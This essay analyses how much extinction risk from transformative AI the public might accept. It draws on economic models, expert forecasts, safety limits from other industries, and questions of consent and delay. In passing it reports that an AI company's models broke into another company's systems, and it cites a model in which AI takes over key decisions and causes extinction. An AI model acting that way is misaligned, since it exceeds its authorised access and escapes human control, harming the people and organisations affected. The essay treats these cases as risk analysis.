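In the simpler of the two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, and each of those years carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society decides when to stop. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because a 1% chance of losing something worth ten years' consumption exactly offsets a 10% gain.

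Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life takes 40 years to rise from six years' consumption to ten. By then, consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

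The 33% is the total risk at the point where one more year is no longer worth it, which differs from a survey's maximum acceptable risk. Someone who could only accept or refuse the whole 55-fold increase would accept a risk of up to 40%.

Jones's other model is closer to a survey question, because AI poses a single risk of extinction, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

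| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2, the limit for unlimited consumption is half the 14.3% in the simple calculation, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) summarised the limit for a risk aversion of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That fits his results for 3, but the paper's figures for 2 are between 4% and 5%.

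### Why longer lives raise the limit

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumer goods do. If lifespans doubled and people valued all future years equally, the future would be worth twice as much, and a 50% risk would be acceptable. Jones's limits are lower because he gives distant years less weight. With that weighting, halving the death rate makes the future only a third more valuable, which justifies a risk of about 25% before counting any extra consumption.

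Giving distant years more weight can raise or lower the limit. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers Jones's limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Part of that rise comes from assuming that births stay the same while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever.

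The same reasoning applies to Noetel's Australian survey, which suggested a median limit of around 1% in return for a stable climate and 20 more years of life. For someone who expects to live another 40 years, gaining 20 more would justify a risk of 20/60, or 33%, even if the catastrophe killed everyone. If that person values each year 3% less than the one before, the limit falls to 16%. This is about 16 times the survey's median, even without counting the benefits of a stable climate.

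In the model, older people also accept more risk. If everyone gained the same 20 years and valued all years equally, a person with ten years left would accept a risk of up to 67%, and one with 65 years left only 24%. A survey could check whether older people are more willing to accept this bargain.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower limits from a similar model. They define transformative AI as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans. In their model, extinction requires that such AI arrives and takes over the important decisions. Extinction then follows either at once, if the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing, or later, if it cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. If every step has a 50% chance, the total risk is about 19%, with 12.5% from immediate extinction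 and 6.25% from later extinction.

They then ask what risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept. In their preferred case, risk aversion is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%.

| What AI might do | When the planner would develop it |
|---|---|
| Cause extinction at once or not at all | If the risk is below 0.28% |
| Cause extinction after 50 years, with a 0.003% risk of doing so at once | If the later risk is below 1.2% |
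| Certainly cause extinction on a known date | If the date is at least 196 years away |
| Create a danger that keeps growing with consumption | Never |

One passage of the paper gives the first limit as 0.0028%, but the paper's results table and summary both support 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the first limit is 45%.

The 0.28% comes mainly from an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at bare subsistence and measure consumption in multiples of that level, rather than fitting their model to the value of a statistical life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. If a year of life were instead worth six years' consumption, as Jones assumes, and everything else stayed the same, the planner would accept a risk of about 16%. The 0.28%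 is therefore poor evidence that a survey limit of a few percent is too high.

### Paying to make the risk smaller

People who would accept a risk may still want to pay to reduce it. Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his main case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

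Jones estimates that after ten years, the remaining life of today's 40-year-old will be worth about 120 years' consumption. Avoiding a 0.5% chance of losing it is therefore worth 60% of one year's consumption. After accounting for how well spending reduces the risk, he finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

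These results don't depend on valuing future generations. If people also value a future population the size of today's, the main estimate rises to 29.5%. According to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones thinks safety spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. So a public that would accept a 1% risk in exchange for the benefits of AI could also reasonably support very large spending on safety.

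### When everyone faces the same risk

These calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random 10% of people. With logarithmic utility, killing one person in ten at random and doubling everyone else's consumption counts as an improvement, because a 90% chance of a life worth 6.693 is worth 6.02, slightly more than the original 6. The public would surely reject that plan, so the model must leave out something about how people view the deaths of others. It also leaves out any special objection to extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two risks differently, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

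Growiec and Prettner suggest a reason why humanity might accept less risk of extinction than individuals accept of their own deaths. When people die separately, their children and communities live on. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, express this with a yearly chance m of individual death and a yearly chance M of extinction. A person's chance of surviving t years is

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

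Someone who cares only about their own life should therefore mind both risks equally. But if births replace deaths, a family line survives t years with probability (1 − M)^t, which depends on the yearly risk of extinction, M, but not on the yearly risk of individual death, m. A 1% yearly risk of extinction gives the family line only a 37% chance of lasting a century, while the same risk of individual death doesn't affect its survival.

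Evolution may have given people a similar aversion. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) describes Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen's 1969 result that a population's long-run growth depends on the arithmetic mean of its members' outcomes when risks are separate, but on the geometric mean when risks are shared. If a tenth of each generation dies childless and the rest leave 1.2 descendants each, the population grows by 8% a generation. If there is instead a 10% chance in each generation that everyone dies childless, the geometric mean is zero, because one such generation ends the population. This could explain why people dread shared risks, but it doesn't show that they are right to, and caring about one's descendants is a better justification.

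Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that a higher discount rate can represent this extra aversion, but that doesn't work for an immediate risk. In their results for a risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%.

A simpler explanation is that people regard extinction as worse than their own death. Suppose a person regards it as ten times as bad as losing the rest of their own life. With logarithmic utility, the highest risk they would accept for doubled consumption falls from 10.4% to 1.1%. If a person with 40 years left would accept at most a 1% risk for 20 extra years of life, they would have to regard extinction as about 50 times as bad as their own death. That may be reasonable for someone who thinks of their children and everyone else, but such a person should also count the extra years that other people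 would gain.

People who care about extinction may still be unwilling to pay to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to enjoy the future. They then have less reason to give up consumption now to protect it. Someone who refuses to pay for AI safety may therefore be pessimistic about the future rather than tolerant of risk.

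### What a gap could mean

Suppose a survey finds that people would accept a 3% risk of extinction to double their income. The model with logarithmic utility gives 10.4%.

People's preferences may differ from those the model assumes. The 3% would make sense if a year of life were worth about 22 years' consumption instead of six, which would put the value of a life at about $36 million. Economists infer the value of a life mostly from small risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, and people may feel differently about a large risk to everyone. Growiec and Prettner also warn that risk aversion over consumption may be a poor guide to how people feel about extinction.

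In the model, people need about 6% more income, permanently, to make up for each extra percentage point of extinction risk. Researchers can check this figure by calculating it from the survey's weights on income and risk, without using the status-quo constant. If the survey gives 25%, for example, respondents are more averse to extinction than the model assumes.

If the survey also gives about 6%, the gap probably comes from something the model omits, such as loss of autonomy, loss of meaningful work or distrust of AI companies. To explain the gap, the omitted factors would have to be as bad as losing 40% of the doubled income, so people would judge the AI future as if it made them only 20% richer. The weights on work and human control and the status-quo constant should show whether this is plausible.

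Concern for future generations would instead increase the weight people put on risk, because it makes extinction worse. Researchers can look for this concern by comparing people's answers under the two definitions of catastrophe. People who care about future generations should accept less than a tenth as much risk of extinction as of a catastrophe that kills one in ten and lets the survivors rebuild.

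Survey error can produce the same gap, for example if respondents treat every stated risk as if it were about three times as large. But agreement with the model wouldn't prove that the survey is accurate, because the model produces a wide range of limits under plausible assumptions.

Comparing how the limit varies between people is more informative. With a risk aversion of 2, the model predicts that people with half the average consumption would accept a 16.7% risk to double their consumption, while people with twice the average would accept only 3.7%. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation, people with high incomes put less emphasis on safety than others. The participants weren't choosing between stated risks, so this doesn't refute the model, but a choice experiment could test the prediction directly.

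Researchers can also use the model to identify impossible answers. Jones notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people would give up their consumption to stay alive. Doubling consumption can therefore at most double the value of life, so it could justify a risk of no more than 50%. If respondents accept a 60% risk of extinction for doubled income alone, the researcher should check whether they read the row about risk.

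## Using the result beside forecasts and safety limits

Suppose a survey passes these checks and shows that the median adult would accept up to a 2% added risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years. A government can't tell from this figure alone whether to allow the development of transformative AI. It also needs an estimate of the risk and a way to turn a limit for society into rules for particular companies.

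### Matching the survey to the forecast

Researchers can compare a forecast with the public's 2% limit only if both refer to the same catastrophe under the same conditions. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, the average estimate was 21.5%. These estimates are far above 2%, but the experts' threshold for a catastrophe was far lower than the death of one person in ten. It was more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or less tangible harm on a similar scale.

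The experts made those estimates for a world without new precautions against AI risks. When they assumed governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the chance stayed above 10% for only five risks, although it was above 5% for all 24. If a survey tells respondents that the stated risk already accounts for safety measures, researchers should compare the answers with forecasts that also account for such measures.

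A forecast may also include the possibility that transformative AI never arrives, whereas respondents judge a future in which it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years and a 50% chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. If only transformative AI could cause the catastrophe, the forecast risk is 5%/50%, or 10%, in a future where it arrives, which is the kind of future respondents judged.

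This adjustment relies on forecasts of when the technology will arrive, and those forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

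The other outcomes described in the survey also have to match those in the forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. People who accept a 2% risk of catastrophe in return for cures and higher incomes haven't also accepted this risk to democracy unless the survey mentioned it.

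### Converting between periods

If the danger is the same every year, a risk of p over t years corresponds to a yearly risk of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

A 2% risk over 20 years is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.10% a year. Dividing 2% by 20 gives almost the same answer, but dividing gives too low a figure for large risks. A 50% risk over 20 years is 3.4% a year, not 2.5%.

Respondents who agreed to a 2% risk over 20 years, or about 0.10% a year, haven't agreed to the total risk of about 7% that this rate would produce by 2100. It is safer to convert the forecast to the survey's 20-year period and leave the tolerance as it is.

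The Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast is suitable because it counts only catastrophes that kill at least one in ten people. The experts' median estimate was 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. At constant yearly rates, these become 2.8% and 0.5% over the next 20 years. Rapid progress therefore adds about 2.3 percentage points, slightly more than the public's 2% limit. But most of the danger may come in the years when AI first becomes able to cause a catastrophe. If all the risk through 2100 fell within the next 20 years, rapid progress would add 8 points, four times the limit. These figures also compare rapid progress with slow progress rather than with a halt, which would presumably be safer still.

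### What experts now expect

In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 18.3%. In the project's 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% on one wording of the question. Researchers answered the newer survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Only 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

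The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts more recently, in late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. But they answered before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a September estimate from Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values. The table includes his estimate, though it is only one person's view, because it has received so much attention from politicians and journalists.

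| Who gave the forecast | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026, if progress is rapid | AI-related catastrophe kills at least one in ten people | 2100 | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025, without new precautions | Over a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | Within 5 years | Mean 21.5% |
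| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Within 10 years | Above 10% |

The three 10% figures describe very different dangers. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is just over 1% a year, while 10% by 2100 is about 0.14% a year.

Experts who answer the same question also disagree widely. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes, and 26% gave at least 25%. If the public's limit were 12%, the median forecast would fall within it and the mean would exceed it. A government that considers every forecaster equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the overall probability is then the average of their forecasts. But the highest forecasts strongly affect the mean, and the median is a better guide to what a typical researcher believes.

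Some critics doubt that such forecasts mean much. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told the same outlet that making a virus capable of wiping out humanity requires many steps in exactly the right order, so an attempt would probably fail. If the critics are right, the forecasts are too weak to prove whether the risk from AI is above or below a 2% limit. The decision then depends on whether developers have to show that the risk is acceptable or governments have to show that it isn't.

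Given this disagreement, the most useful policy statement is conditional. For example, a government could say that most adults would accept the stated bargain if it added less than 2 percentage points of risk over 20 years, and that the median expert forecast puts the added risk between about 2 and 8 points, depending on when the danger comes. This is a reason to demand more safety before going ahead, but it doesn't show that AI is exactly four times too dangerous.

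### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites numerical limits already used in two other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those two levels, operators should, as a general principle, reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

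A 2% risk over 20 years is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. If the catastrophe kills one in ten people, each person's yearly chance of dying in it is 1 in 10,000, which is at the edge of the band considered unacceptable for nuclear risks. If it kills everyone, that chance is ten times higher. The hourly risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 9 million, over 100 times the aviation limit, and the catastrophe would kill hundreds of millions of people, while the aviation limit covers the loss of one aircraft.

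These comparisons don't show that the public's limit is too high, because people may reasonably accept more danger for a larger benefit. Doubled incomes and cures for most diseases are a much larger benefit than one more hour of flying or one more power station. However, the nuclear figures as cited don't account for how many people would die at once, which many people think matters in itself.

The maximum acceptable risk from a survey resembles the upper of the two nuclear bands, above which a risk is unacceptable. Developers cannot stop improving safety once they reach that level.

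### Dividing the limit among companies

The 2% covers all transformative AI, whoever builds it. Suppose ten companies each develop AI with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. To keep the total at 2%, each company would have to keep its own risk to about 0.2%. If each released two models a year for 20 years, the limit for each model would be about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

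Equal shares are only one possible rule. A regulator could give larger shares to companies whose AI brings larger benefits, auction the shares, or keep some back for companies that don't exist yet. A national regulator would also have to reserve part of the total for foreign developers. The survey can't settle how to divide the risk, because respondents judged only the total. Some of the risk also can't be attributed to any one company, for example if competition leads all of them to test less carefully.

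Companies can avoid the problem by counting only the risk they add to what others have already created, which is called marginal risk. Suppose ten companies could each release a model that helps terrorists make a deadly virus. Once nine have done so, the tenth adds almost no risk, and each company can make that argument about its own model. All ten models could pass a test of marginal risk even if together they created a 5% risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise unnoticed this way because developers measure marginal risk against shifting baselines.

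Some developers' safety policies allow this reasoning. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI found clauses about marginal risk in the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's policy, which it replaced in February 2026, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous AI without equivalent protection, though it would then also press the US government to regulate.

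### What developers say about acceptable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the European Union also said they intended to define such thresholds. Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors.

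SaferAI's assessment covers the twelve companies that had published policies. None expressed its risk tolerance as a probability of a given amount of harm, so a survey result can't be compared with a company's figure. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what chance of such harm would be acceptable.

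The researchers also scored each company on whether it consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators about its risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to research and to information shared through industry forums, which falls well short of public consultation. The researchers read only the published policies, so companies may have consulted people without saying so, but the public can't check a process that hasn't been described.

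Most developers rely instead on capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as the ability to help a novice build a weapon, that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the AI and what defences exist. To connect a capability threshold to the public's 2%, a company would need to know its share of that 2%, estimate how often the capability would lead to mass death, and show that its safeguards keep the risk within its share.

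Even then, the estimate could be wrong, so Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. A company whose estimate could be five times too low would have to keep the estimated risk below 0.04% to be confident of staying within a 0.2% share.

### Should public tolerance set the limit?

Experts may know more than the public about how likely a catastrophe is, but they have no special authority to decide what risk is worth taking. The public would bear most of the consequences. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. If nobody asks the public how much risk it would accept, companies will in effect decide for it when they choose which safeguards are good enough.

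A survey is not consent, however. Nearly half the public could refuse a risk just below the median limit and still have to live with it. A government could protect more of these people by requiring a larger majority. In the earlier invented example, 70% of people would accept a 1% risk and the other 30% would accept none. A simple or two-thirds majority rule would allow a 1% risk, but a three-quarters rule would allow none.

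Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over transformative AI. Supporters of AI can fairly reply that people who die of diseases AI could have cured never consented to a halt. But imposing a halt isn't quite like risking extinction, because extinction is permanent and a later government can end a halt.

Adults have to answer for children, who can't give meaningful consent, and future generations can't be surveyed. Extinction would prevent future generations from existing, while a delay of a few decades would do them very little harm, so their interests favour more caution than those of a sick adult alive today. Researchers could ask some respondents to choose on behalf of people born in 2100. The answers would show how much living people care about future generations, but living people would still be making the decision.

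People in other countries would face the same catastrophe. American adults are only about 3% of the world's population, so even a perfect American survey leaves out nearly everyone at risk. A survey in many countries would help, but someone would have to decide how to combine the results. Counting every person equally gives India and China great influence, while counting every country equally gives a citizen of Iceland thousands of times as much weight as a citizen of India.

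The benefits may also go to people other than those the survey described. Higher income was worth 6 points of risk in the invented weights used to calculate a 2% limit. A household that got the cures but no extra income would therefore have a limit of −4%, and would reject the AI future even if it added no risk. A government that relies on the 2% has to make sure households receive the extra income.

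### Delay as a third option

Besides keeping the status quo or accepting transformative AI as soon as companies can build it, governments could delay it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That figure combines slowing and stopping, so it doesn't show how many would be satisfied with a delay.

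Accepting a catastrophe risk now can be better than never having transformative AI but still worse than waiting. Suppose people value 20 years of its benefits as much as avoiding 2 points of catastrophe risk, and every year counts equally. A five-year delay then loses them benefits worth 0.5 points. Suppose also that safety research during the delay removes four fifths of the risk. The table shows the net value of each option, in points of risk.

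| Risk if development goes ahead now | Go ahead now | Wait five years | Never develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +1.5 | +1.4 | 0 |
| 1% | +1.0 | +1.3 | 0 |
| 10% | −8.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

At a 1% risk, going ahead is within the public's limit, but waiting is better. Waiting gives up almost nothing if the risk is really 0.5% and avoids most of the loss if it is 10%. When experts disagree so widely, an option that does fairly well under most forecasts is attractive. Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, which compares options in this way and which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They note that its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

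The case for delay depends on AI becoming safer in the meantime. If the risk stayed at 1%, waiting would be worth only 0.5 points and going ahead would be better. The same would be true if one country waited while others developed equally dangerous AI.

A choice experiment can include delay as another option, with its own starting date and risk. Researchers then add a term to the model:

V = a + b·x − c·p − d·T

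Here, T is the length of the delay in years and d is the weight people put on each year of delay. The ratio c/d is the number of years they would wait to remove one percentage point of risk. If c is 0.10 and d is 0.02, they would wait five years. Without an option to delay, people who want transformative AI later may choose the status quo, and researchers may wrongly conclude that they refuse to accept any risk.

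### Asking a panel to deliberate

A survey can't easily explain all these options or resolve conflicts between groups. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input through panels of people with different interests. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through similar deliberation, and they developed their own advice partly through a roundtable and a workshop for people from universities, industry, civil society and government. Such meetings are a useful source of knowledge, but most participants are specialists.

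A citizens' panel of randomly selected members of the public could spend several weekends questioning experts who disagree about the risk, comparing immediate development with delay, and discussing how to divide the benefits. Some members could be assigned to argue for children, future generations or people abroad. The panel could also reject the idea of a single acceptable percentage of risk and propose conditions instead, such as an international agreement or guaranteed payments to households.

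A panel of 100 people is too small to measure public opinion precisely, since a yes-or-no vote would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The organisers can also influence the outcome through their choice of experts and briefing papers. It therefore seems best to combine the panel with surveys. The panel could start with the first survey's full distribution of risk limits and recommend a policy, and a second survey could then test whether people who weren't on the panel would accept it.
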